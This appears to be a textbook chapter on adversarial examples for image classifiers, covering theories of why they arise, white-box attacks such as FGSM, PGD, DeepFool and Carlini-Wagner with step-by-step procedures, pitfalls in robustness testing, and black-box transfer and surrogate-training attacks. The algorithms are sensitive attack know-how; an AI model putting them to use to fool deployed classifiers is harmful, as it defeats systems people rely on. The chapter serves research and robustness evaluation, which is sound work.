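Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are nearly linear, whereas Szegedy's group had suspected that extreme nonlinearity created pockets of them. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), for instance, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the whole network is nearly linear around an image, the sum in the worked example applies to it as well, and thousands of tiny changes can add up to a wrong label. Unlike the pockets, near-linearity also explains why classifiers with no hidden layer fail.

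To check whether adversarial examples occur only in small pockets, the team took an image of a 4 and varied ε along the attack direction. The network's ten class scores rose and fell in visibly straight segments, and the wrong labels held over a wide range of ε. Under the linear view, any large enough perturbation that points closely enough along the loss gradient will cause an error, which would help explain why other models often misclassify the same image.

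A linear score also keeps growing with distance from the training data. When the team fed images of random noise to an ordinary maxout network trained on MNIST, the network assigned 98.35% of them to some digit with more than 50% probability. The softmax classifier did so for 59.8% and the RBF network for none.

The success of the attack is weaker evidence for this explanation. It shows that the gradient at the original image is enough to find a misclassified image at that budget, and therefore that the model is not robust there. But the loss could bend, flatten or dip between the two images and still end up high enough to change the label. If the score were exactly linear, a single step would also be the strongest possible attack, yet attacks that take many small steps do considerably better on neural networks.

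In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) object to the explanation even for linear classifiers. They argue that the shift εmn grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score it has to overcome. They enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of inputs by 51, and trained a linear SVM on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To fool them on 99% of the digits, the attack needed an L2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

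They also built two classes of 100 by 100 images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained SVM ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. An attacker must therefore turn the right half mid-grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would also be undecided about that image.

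The ratio from the worked example explains both results. Enlarging a digit raises the score and the sum of the weights by the same factor, so the budget needed stays the same. Although both classifiers are perfectly linear, that budget is 0.5 in the black-and-white problem and 0.05 in the worked example. Goodfellow and colleagues are right that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs, but their stronger claim, that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause them, is wrong.

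Tanay and Griffin propose instead that the boundary between the classes tilts until it lies close to the data. Suppose each image consists of two numbers. The first is 1 in class A and −1 in class B, and the second is always 0. One classifier uses the first number as its score, and another uses the first number plus ten times the second. The two classifiers agree on every real image. An attacker has to move the first number by 1, halfway to the other class, to fool the first classifier, but can fool the second by changing the second number by slightly more than 0.1. Photographs also hardly vary in some directions, and a classifier can put a large weight on such a direction without losing accuracy. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changed the labels of only 0.2% of the data.

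They then trained SVMs on the 3s and 7s with seven levels of regularisation, which penalises large weights. The boundary was about 4 degrees away from the one that assigns each digit to the nearer class average under the strongest penalty, and 83 degrees away under the weakest. The classifiers with weak penalties overfitted, making fewer errors on the training digits but more on new ones. They also failed after much fainter changes, which looked like random noise, as the panda's perturbation does. With moderate or strong penalties, the changes needed were plainly visible and resembled parts of a 3 or a 7.

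This makes tilting a good explanation for linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin suspect that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear form of the same overfitting, but they offer this only as a hypothesis. Overfitting is hard to reconcile with the weaknesses that Szegedy's networks shared, because those networks had no training images in common. Regularisation is not a straightforward remedy either. After a standard rescaling of the pixel data, a regularised SVM with a test error of 1.5% failed at changes of around 10⁻¹⁸.

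*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested directly whether deep networks are linear around an image. A network of ReLUs divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. The paper's algorithm finds every point at which a straight line passes from one region to the next. Sotoudeh and Thakur drew one line from an image to its FGSM version, which the network misclassified, and another to a copy with equally large random changes. If the network were linear around the image, neither line would cross into another region, but both crossed many. In one set of tests on normally trained networks, the attack line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions as the random line. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so in roughly a quarter of cases the attack line crossed no more regions than the random one.

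Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that crossing many regions would not matter if the slope were nearly the same in all of them. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the attack line and found an average difference of more than 250%. The slope was not nearly constant, but the gradient may still have pointed the same way, because one that became three and a half times as long without changing direction would also differ by 250%. Such a change might not weaken FGSM at all, since it uses only the signs of the gradient.

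They also found that networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer regions over the same distance. This made them more linear, the opposite of what we would expect if too much linearity were the problem. The formula for the smallest budget suggests that a linear score can be harder to attack than a curved one if it changes more slowly compared with the classifier's margin. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) similarly argues that linearity makes gradient attacks possible, but that the vulnerability depends on which directions are sensitive.

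Some researchers still treat the original explanation as settled. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) measures how linear a network is by how much accuracy it loses under FGSM. By that measure, networks trained to resist the attack would count as less linear, the opposite of what Sotoudeh and Thakur found in their count.

### Errors in high-dimensional space

Other explanations concern the space of images instead of the network. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, including Goodfellow, wrote in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018) that there was no consensus on the cause. They studied an artificial problem in which they could calculate everything. The data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere a point is on.

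A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet an attack that searched only the surface of the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that this must happen to any classifier with a small but fixed error rate. In high dimensions, almost the whole surface of a sphere lies close to its equator, no matter where the equator is drawn. A classifier would have to gather its errors in a cap around one pole to keep them as far as possible from most points. But a cap that covers even 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, where most of the points are. The average distance to the nearest error is then at most about 2.33/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and 2.33 is the number of standard deviations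 that cuts off the top 1% of a bell curve. In 500 dimensions, this is 0.10. Several trained networks came close to the limit for their own error rates, so a different architecture could hardly have moved the errors further away without also lowering the error rate.

The theorem does not rule out a classifier that makes no errors, and such classifiers exist for the spheres. A simple network with squared units reached a perfect solution when the team supplied fresh data throughout training. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) builds a nearly perfect and robust classifier from a modest number of points by linking every pair closer than a set distance. Two points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart and two on the outer sphere 1.84, so with a threshold in between, the inner points are all linked and the outer ones stay isolated. Moving a point slightly rarely changes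 its links. Even here, then, classifiers are vulnerable because they have learned the task imperfectly, not because of the dimension alone.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended this kind of proof to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. A random member of the class is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of an error, with a probability of at least

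1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density of the class, which is 1 if its images spread evenly over all possible pixel values. In that case the guarantee is 99.97% at a distance of only 1. Real classes are far more concentrated. If the frog images in CIFAR-10 used only half the range of each of their 3,072 values, U would be at least 2 to the power of 3,072, or about 10⁹²⁵. Even at a distance of 10, nearly half the typical distance between two images of random noise, the factor multiplying U shrinks only to about 10⁻²⁷⁵, so the formula guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues note that the guarantee is especially weak for L-infinity budgets, and conclude that the distribution of the data, rather than the number of dimensions, is the primary cause of vulnerability. Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits support this conclusion.

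*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) avoids assumptions about the data by considering all possible images, and its limits apply to human vision too. Limits this general cannot explain why a network labels an image a gibbon when people see a panda. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, treats the spheres result as a warning about geometry that is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

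Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also consider what the network has learned. They started from images of random noise and followed the gradient until a CIFAR-10 network assigned each one to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary network, the resulting images varied in an estimated 3,060 of 3,072 independent directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the same class. A class that fills nearly the whole space is close to every image, including images of other classes. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had classes with fewer dimensions, though even the best still had about 250.

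They also found that larger classes are closer to random noise. This is partly due to the method, because a noise image that needs only a tiny change to enter the class is still almost pure noise afterward, and a collection of noise images varies in nearly every direction. The two measurements therefore overlap, and neither explains why training produces such large classes.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the shortest path from each of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs to another label, then for the shortest path at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to another label grew slowly and smoothly, and it usually stayed short in random directions between the ones they had found. This contradicts the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets and supports the broad regions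 that Goodfellow and colleagues described. But the decision boundary curved more in the directions from the search than in random ones. Adversarial training moved the boundary further from the images and also made it flatter.

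## Stronger attacks that take many steps

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once, at the original image, and relies on it all the way to the edge of the budget. This can go wrong if the loss is curved. Suppose an attacker may change two pixel values by a and b, each by at most 1 in either direction, and the loss is

a + 0.2b − 1.5ab

The classifier makes an error when the loss exceeds 0.8. At the starting point (0, 0), the gradient is (1, 0.2), so raising either value raises the loss. One full step therefore leads to (1, 1), where the loss is 1 + 0.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, and the attack fails. The last term of the formula doesn't affect the gradient at the start, because a and b are both zero there, but it outweighs the other two terms at (1, 1).

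Steps of half the size succeed. The first leads to (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is 0.225. The attacker recomputes the gradient there and gets (0.25, −0.55), so the second value should now go down. The next step leads to (1, 0), where the loss is 1.0 and the classifier makes an error. Two more half steps would reach (1, −1), where the loss is 2.3, the highest possible within the budget.

### The basic iterative method

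Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned the fast gradient sign method into a loop of this kind. Their main interest was in printed photographs, but the loop became a standard attack on digital images. It works as follows:

1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
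4. Clip any value that is now more than ε from its original or outside the valid range.
5. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

In a formula, each pass computes

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)))

Kurakin and colleagues set the step size α to 1 on the scale from 0 to 255 and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps. That makes 5 steps for a budget of 4, and 20 for a budget of 16. They chose the rule by judgement, to reach the edge of the budget without the experiments needing too much computation. The rule leaves few spare steps to correct a wrong move. With a budget of 4 and 5 steps, a pixel value that moves the wrong way once ends up 3 away from its original instead of 4.

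They tested the method on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. At a budget of 4, the network classified 12.7% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 33.3% after a single step. The two figures come from different random sets of 102 images, but a 20-point gap is too large to be explained by the choice of images. On the full set of 50,000 images, the single step roughly halved the accuracy at the smallest budget they tried, and raising the budget to 32 hardly lowered it further. We would expect this if the gradient at the original image is a good guide only close to that image.

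Kurakin and colleagues also ran a version that targeted the label the network ranked least likely. At a budget of 8, the network no longer classified any of the 102 images correctly.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues pointed out that this loop is essentially projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimising a function within limits. "Projected" means that when a step leaves the permitted region, the method moves the point back into it, as the 2013 attack by Biggio's group already did. For an L-infinity budget, the clipping in step 4 does this. For an L2 budget, the program shrinks the whole perturbation. With a budget of 2.5, for example, a perturbation of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (1.5, 2).

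Their version runs the same loop as the basic iterative method, but first moves each pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε. The tester can repeat this from several random starts and count the attack as successful if any run causes an error.

The two-value example shows why one start may not be enough. The run from (0, 0) succeeded, but a run of half steps from (−0.5, 0.8) moves to (−1, 1) and stays there. The gradient at (−1, 1) points out of the permitted region along both coordinates, so clipping undoes every further step. The loss there is 0.7, a local maximum just below the threshold of 0.8, so this run fails.

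To test how much the starting point matters for real networks, Mądry and colleagues attacked individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images from 100,000 random starting points each. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, but their final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no other attack based on the gradient of the loss would find much higher losses, which would make PGD "universal" among such attacks.

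They then attacked two networks that they had trained to resist PGD, at the usual budgets of 0.3 and 8/255.

| Network | Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One step | 1 | 95.6 |
| MNIST | 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 93.2 |
| MNIST | 100 steps, 1 start | 100 | 91.8 |
| MNIST | 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4 |
| MNIST | 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | One step | 1 | 56.1 |
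| CIFAR-10 | 7 steps | 7 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 steps | 20 | 45.8 |

A tester who used only the single-step attack would have put the defended MNIST network's error rate at 4.4%, but the strongest attack in the table gives 10.7%. The extra steps are mainly useful for testing defences, since a single step already reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4% on an undefended MNIST network.

The gains from restarts also show a practical limit of the conjecture. Even if every run ends with a similar loss, a small difference in loss can change the label the classifier gives to an image close to the boundary.

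### Adding momentum

If the steps are too large, the loop can keep returning to the same points. In the two-value example, the first full step moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The gradient there is (−0.5, −1.3), so the next full step moves back to (0, 0), and the attack alternates between the two points forever.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, made the loop steadier by letting each step depend on earlier gradients too. The program keeps a running total g, which starts at zero. At every step it computes

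gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇ₓJ(xₖ, y) / (sum of the absolute values of that gradient)

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁)

The division keeps a single large gradient from dominating the total. The constant μ sets how much of the old total to keep. When μ is 0, the method is the same as the basic iterative method, and when μ is 1, it gives all earlier gradients equal weight. The step size α is the budget divided by the number of steps, so the image can't leave the permitted region and only needs clipping to the valid pixel range.

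Momentum keeps the attack in the example from going in a circle, even with full steps, which now require clipping. After the first step, the total is (0.83, 0.17). The gradient at (1, 1), after the division, is (−0.28, −0.72), so the total becomes (0.56, −0.56) when μ is 1. The second step therefore keeps the first value at its limit of 1 and lowers the second to 0, reaching (1, 0), where the classifier makes an error.

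Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 16 out of 255. The single-step attack fooled it on 72.3% of them. The ten-step loop fooled it on all of them with or without momentum, so this test could not measure whether momentum strengthens a white-box attack. Momentum clearly helped when they showed the same altered images to another network, Inception v4, which was fooled by 28.2% of the single-step images, 22.8% of those from the plain loop, and 48.8% of those from the loop with momentum. Dong and colleagues explain that the plain loop fits its perturbation too closely to one model. Their method won both attack contests at NIPS 2017, a large machine-learning conference.

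### DeepFool

PGD and its relatives spend a fixed budget. Other attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error, as Szegedy's group did. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from the linear case, which has an exact answer. If a linear classifier with two classes has the score f(x) = w · x + b, the shortest way to the boundary, measured in L2, runs at right angles to it:

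r = −f(x) · w / |w|²

The length of this perturbation is the distance to the boundary, |f(x)| / |w|, where |w| is the L2 norm of the weights. If the weights are (3, 4) and the score is 10, then |w| is 5 and the distance is 2. The perturbation is (−1.2, −1.6), which lowers the score by 3.6 + 6.4 = 10, to zero.

For a neural network, DeepFool applies the formula repeatedly:

1. Compute the score and its gradient at the current image, and treat the network as a linear classifier with that gradient as its weights.
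2. Move the image to the boundary of this linear classifier.
3. Repeat from the new image until the network's label changes.
4. Multiply the total perturbation by 1.02, so that the image ends up slightly past the boundary instead of on it.

If there are more than two classes, the program calculates the distance to the boundary with each other class and moves towards the nearest boundary. It needs a gradient for every class it considers, so each round takes more computation than a step of PGD.

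The method is greedy and may miss the smallest change. In the two-value example, with the boundary set at a loss of 0.8, the first round moves from (0, 0) to (0.77, 0.15), where the loss is only 0.62. The second round moves to (0.86, 0.04), where the loss is 0.82, and the attack stops at a distance of 0.86 from the start. But the point (0.60, −0.29) also causes an error and is only 0.67 from the start. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to find the minimum.

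On GoogLeNet, the ImageNet classifier from the panda example, the L2 norm of DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's norm, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. This comparison favors DeepFool, because the sign method is designed for L-infinity and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave it a single budget for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. Their comparison with the search by Szegedy's group is fairer, and it shows that DeepFool's gain was mostly in speed. On one CIFAR-10 network, the perturbations were almost the same size (2.3% and 2.4% of the image's norm), but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and the older search took more than 50.

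### The saliency-map attack

An attacker with an L0 budget may change each chosen pixel by any amount, so the main problem is choosing the pixels. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues chose them using what they called the forward derivative, a table of how fast each class's score changes as each pixel gets brighter (*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, 2015). For an MNIST digit, the table has 784 × 10 entries. It keeps each pixel's effects on the ten classes separate, whereas the gradient of the loss combines them into one number per pixel.

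A pixel is useful to the attacker if brightening it raises the score of the target class and lowers the combined score of the others. The product of these two effects is the pixel's saliency. Very few pixels meet both conditions alone, so the attack searches for pairs that meet them together. Suppose brightening one pixel changes the target's score at a rate of 5 and the other classes' combined score at a rate of 0.1, while a second pixel has rates of −0.5 and −6. Each pixel fails one condition, but their combined rates of 4.5 and −5.9 meet both.

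The attack then runs as follows:

1. Compute the forward derivative at the current image.
2. Find the pair of unused pixels with the highest saliency.
3. Turn both pixels fully white and remove them from the search.
4. Repeat until the network outputs the target label or the attack reaches its limit on changed pixels.

Papernot and colleagues attacked LeNet, an early convolutional network, on 30,000 MNIST digits, aiming for each of the nine wrong labels in turn. The attack could change at most 14.5% of the pixels and succeeded in 97.10% of cases. The successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. Turning pixels black instead of white succeeded in only 64.7% of cases.

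White specks on a black background are easy to see, so Papernot and colleagues also asked people to read the digits. Their volunteers correctly read 95.3% of the unaltered digits and about 90% of the digits with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed. Most of the altered digits therefore still count as adversarial examples, even though the changes are visible.

The search for pairs becomes very slow on larger images. An MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, while a 299 by 299 ImageNet photograph, with three colour values per pixel, has about 36 billion pairs of values.

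### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the approach of Szegedy's group, which minimises the size of the perturbation and a measure of failure together. They wanted a stronger test of defensive distillation, a defence that had stopped the attacks of the time. Their L2 attack looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

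|δ|² + c · f(x + δ), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

The function f replaces the loss. It uses the logits, which are the scores that a network computes just before it turns them into probabilities. If Z(i) is the logit of class i and t is the target label,

f = max(largest Z(i) among the other classes − Z(t), −κ)

Suppose the logits are 7 for dog, 4 for cat and 1 for truck, and the target is cat. Then f is 7 − 4 = 3, and it falls as the gap between dog and cat narrows. With κ at 0, f stays at zero once the cat logit is higher than the dog logit, and the program can then improve the result only by shrinking the perturbation. With a larger κ, the program continues until the cat logit is higher by κ, so the classifier makes the error with more confidence.

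The usual loss makes it hard to balance the two terms. Carlini and Wagner found that its gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰ around the original images and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial examples. The constant c therefore has to be very large to start the search, and is then far too large for the rest of it. They compared seven versions of f and called the usual loss the worst, but in their tests with random targets it always succeeded, with distortions about a quarter larger than those of the best version. Three versions based on probabilities failed on roughly half of the images in the same tests.

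They also found a way to avoid clipping. Clipping can disturb optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, because it changes the image behind the optimiser's back. Carlini and Wagner therefore wrote every pixel value in terms of a new variable w:

pixel value = ½ · (tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh only takes values between −1 and 1, so the pixel value stays between 0 and 1 and the image remains valid however the optimiser changes w. A w of 0 gives 0.5 (mid-grey), 2 gives 0.98 and −2 gives 0.02.

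The last part is the search over c. Szegedy's group searched over a similar constant, but theirs multiplied the size of the perturbation, while this one multiplies f, so the effects of high and low values are reversed. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and always succeeded with c above 1, but with larger perturbations. The full attack is:

1. Choose a target label and a value of c.
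2. Run Adam, a standard optimiser, on w for up to 10,000 steps.
3. Lower c if the attack succeeded and raise it if not, halving the range of possible values each time.
4. After about 20 rounds, keep the smallest perturbation that succeeded.
5. Round the pixel values to whole steps out of 255 and check the label again. If rounding has undone the attack, adjust single values until it works.

Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack on Inception v3 succeeded on all 1,000 ImageNet images, with an average L2 change of 0.32. Their implementation of DeepFool needed an average change of 0.91. Changing about 6,700 of an image's 268,203 values by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255 produces an L2 change of 0.32.

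Carlini and Wagner also built attacks for the L0 and L-infinity norms. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack, freezes the pixel whose change contributed least, and repeats until the L2 attack can no longer produce the target label. Minimising the L-infinity norm directly doesn't work well because its gradient affects only the largest change. The optimiser can reduce that change while another grows, then switch back and forth between them. The L-infinity attack instead penalises every change above a limit, and lowers the limit by 10% each time all the changes are below it.

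When Papernot and colleagues started from an all-black image, several of the results looked like the target digits, which suggested that the network had learned something like their shapes. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their stronger L0 attack and could not recognise any of the digits, so the network needed much less than a recognisable digit to output the label.

### Which attack is strongest?

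Carlini and Wagner compared several attacks by the average size of the smallest changes each one found. The table shows results for the easiest wrong label to reach on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and untargeted results on ImageNet. L2 and L-infinity distances are measured with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Norm | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Saliency map (better of two versions) | 17 | 20 | Too slow to run |
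| L0 | Carlini–Wagner | 8.5 | 5.9 | 48 |
| L2 | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| L2 | Carlini–Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| L-infinity | Fast gradient sign | 0.22 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| L-infinity | Basic iterative | 0.14 | 0.0078 | 0.004 |
| L-infinity | Carlini–Wagner | 0.13 | 0.0092 | 0.004 |

Carlini and Wagner's attacks are clearly better for L0 and L2. An evaluation with DeepFool would have made the CIFAR-10 network look five times as robust as it was. For L-infinity, however, the simple loop was about as good and found smaller changes on CIFAR-10, although Carlini and Wagner write that their attacks found smaller changes in every case. Their L-infinity attack was also about ten times slower than the loop. Mądry and colleagues later ran PGD with Carlini and Wagner's objective in place of the usual loss. Their CIFAR-10 network had 46.8% accuracy after 30 steps of this attack and 45.8%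 after 20 steps of ordinary PGD. A tester with an L-infinity budget therefore has little reason to use the more complicated attack.

The attacks differ far more in computation than in strength. The fast gradient sign method computes one gradient per image, the basic iterative method 5 to 20 in its original form, and PGD up to 2,000 in the hardest test by Mądry and colleagues. Carlini and Wagner's search can take 200,000 for each target label, in 20 rounds of 10,000 steps. Most of these steps are a precaution, since the Adam optimizer usually came within 5% of its best result in the first 1,000. No attack in their comparison took more than a few minutes per image, which would hardly deter an attacker but is a lot for a tester with 10,000 images.

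### How testers get it wrong

Most mistakes in running these attacks make a classifier look more robust than it is. The simplest mistake is to take too few steps for their size. In the two-value example, five steps of 0.1 reach only (0.5, −0.1), where the loss is 0.555, and a tester who stopped there would report that the attack had failed. Two more steps raise the loss to 0.955 and cause an error. With a random start, a pixel value may begin at the wrong end of its range and have farther to go. The 40 steps of 0.01 that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST cover a distance of 0.4, but crossing the whole range from −0.3 to 0.3 takes 0.6. This may partly explain why 100 steps did better.

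Larger steps cover the distance sooner but may jump over the errors, as the full steps between (0, 0) and (1, 1) did. A common compromise is a step size of a quarter of the budget. Durgule used 20 such steps with a random start and three restarts in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), enough for each value to cross its range two and a half times. The tester can then double the number of steps or add restarts to see whether accuracy falls further.

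A loss that has stopped rising suggests the run has converged, but not that the classifier is robust. Durgule recorded whole PGD runs on small networks that classify pictures of clothing, and found that two defended networks had similar loss curves but quite different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the first error distinguished the two networks better.

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found five programming errors, some of which stopped an attack from finishing. Different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results. Many implementations return the last image of a run even if an earlier one was better, so the benchmark records the best image from each run. It also gives every attack the same number of passes through the network, because comparing them by steps favours attacks that do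 more computation in each step. These findings are a reason for some caution about older comparisons, including the one by Carlini and Wagner, who wrote their own versions of DeepFool and the two sign methods.

The usual danger with attacks that minimise the change is mistaking the result for the true minimum. DeepFool may stop at an error that is not the nearest, and Carlini and Wagner's attack makes larger changes than necessary if the tester fixes c at a high value instead of searching for it.

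### What testers use now

PGD is still the basic white-box test for L-infinity budgets. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) calls PGD with random restarts the standard reference attack. Older methods are still used too, often to test a defence against a variety of attacks. For example, *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) tests a detector of altered images against the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, among others.

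Published figures on robust accuracy usually come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) says it is widely regarded as the most reliable evaluation so far, and *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) calls it the de facto gold standard. Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that use momentum and adjust the step size as they run (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026). Testers like AutoAttack partly because its settings are fixed, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Fixed settings give them fewer chances to choose a bad step size.

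AutoAttack lowers accuracy moderately more than plain PGD does, and the difference can change how classifiers rank. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports accuracy under both attacks for a series of defended ImageNet classifiers, with a budget of 4/255 and 100 steps of PGD. For eleven of them, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points lower under AutoAttack. One classifier led another by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but trailed it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack.

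AutoAttack is not the strongest attack against every defence. Some defences clean each image with a diffusion model, an image generator that adds random noise and then removes it. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack made such defences look more robust than they were, and one in which PGD did better when it averaged the gradient over many random runs of the defence.

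## Attacking a model whose internals are hidden

Attacks such as PGD and DeepFool need the model's gradient, which an outsider usually can't compute. An outsider may see the model's probabilities, only its labels, or no outputs at all.

### Relying on transfer

An attacker who gets no answers has to attack a surrogate and hope that the results transfer. Momentum makes this more likely, and so does changing the image slightly at every step, which keeps the perturbation from depending on exact pixel positions. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks, including the diverse inputs method, which combines the two ideas:

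1. Choose a surrogate, such as a public ImageNet network.
2. Resize the current image by a random amount and pad it to a fixed size.
3. Compute the surrogate's gradient for this version and add it to the running total that the momentum attack keeps.
4. Move every pixel value of the current image one small step in the direction given by the sign of the total, and clip it to the budget.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually ten times, and submit the result to the target.

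Wang and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, with a budget of 16/255. The table shows the percentage of altered images that each network got wrong. The "other networks" are three convolutional networks and four vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Unlike the review's averages, the averages here leave out the surrogate.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Seven other networks, average | Adversarially trained network |
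|---|---|---|---|
| One step (fast gradient sign) | 49.2 | 28.5 | 40.0 |
| Ten steps (basic iterative) | 99.6 | 19.6 | 39.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 34.3 | 40.6 |
| Diverse inputs | 98.7 | 50.9 | 41.4 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 86.7 | 47.6 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 96.5 | 60.9 |

MEF searches for images whose loss stays high when the pixels change a little. OPS uses gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the image. When the perturbation budget is four times the usual one for ImageNet, hiding an ordinary network's weights gives it almost no protection from OPS.

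The last column, for the adversarially trained network, is harder to interpret because the review counts every wrong label as a success. The first four attacks all score about 40% there, although their strength differs greatly in the other columns, so most of these errors are probably ones that the network also makes on unaltered photographs. Stronger attacks do cause additional errors. DRA, which first retrains the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of the data more closely, reached 70.8%.

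An attacker can also use several surrogates at once. Images altered using momentum and ResNet-50 alone fooled the four transformers 22.8% of the time on average. Attacking ResNet-50 and the three other convolutional networks together raised the average to 54.4%.

### Unfair comparisons between transfer attacks

Many newer methods do not improve on older ones when tested under the same settings. Variance tuning, an early refinement of the momentum attack, had an average success rate of 52.7% across all the models in the review. Ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after it did worse. Wang and colleagues blame missing baselines. For example, some papers tested a method that transforms the image but compared it only with methods that don't, although transformations usually help.

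They also found problems with how researchers test these attacks. Some papers measure success on unrounded pixel values, but a real attacker has to save the image as a file, which rounds them. Newer versions of the standard public networks are harder to fool than older ones, so results depend on which version a paper used. Many recent attacks compute gradients for several copies of the image at every step, and papers often don't report the extra computation.

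Wang and colleagues' results also contradict their review's conclusion that image-transforming attacks designed to produce a chosen label generally do so better than those designed to produce any wrong label. The best of the specialised attacks, Everywhere, produced the chosen label on the seven other networks 54.0% of the time. L2T, a general method that learns which transformations to combine, did so 77.6% of the time when given a target. Against the adversarially trained network, each succeeded on only 0.2% of images.

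### Training a surrogate on the target's labels

A public surrogate may not exist for the attacker's task. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained one using nothing but labels from the target. Random noise made poor training images, so they generated images where the surrogate's output was changing fastest:

1. Collect a few images of the right kind, such as ten of each digit.
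2. Choose an architecture that suits the task.
3. Ask the target to label all the images.
4. Train the surrogate on these labels.
5. Make a new image from each existing one by moving every pixel value by 0.1, in the direction that raises the surrogate's score for the target's label. Add the new images to the collection and return to step 3.

Each round doubles the collection, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds and would become 102,400 after ten. To slow this growth, Papernot and colleagues doubled the collection three times and then added only 400 images per round, so ten rounds took 3,600 queries.

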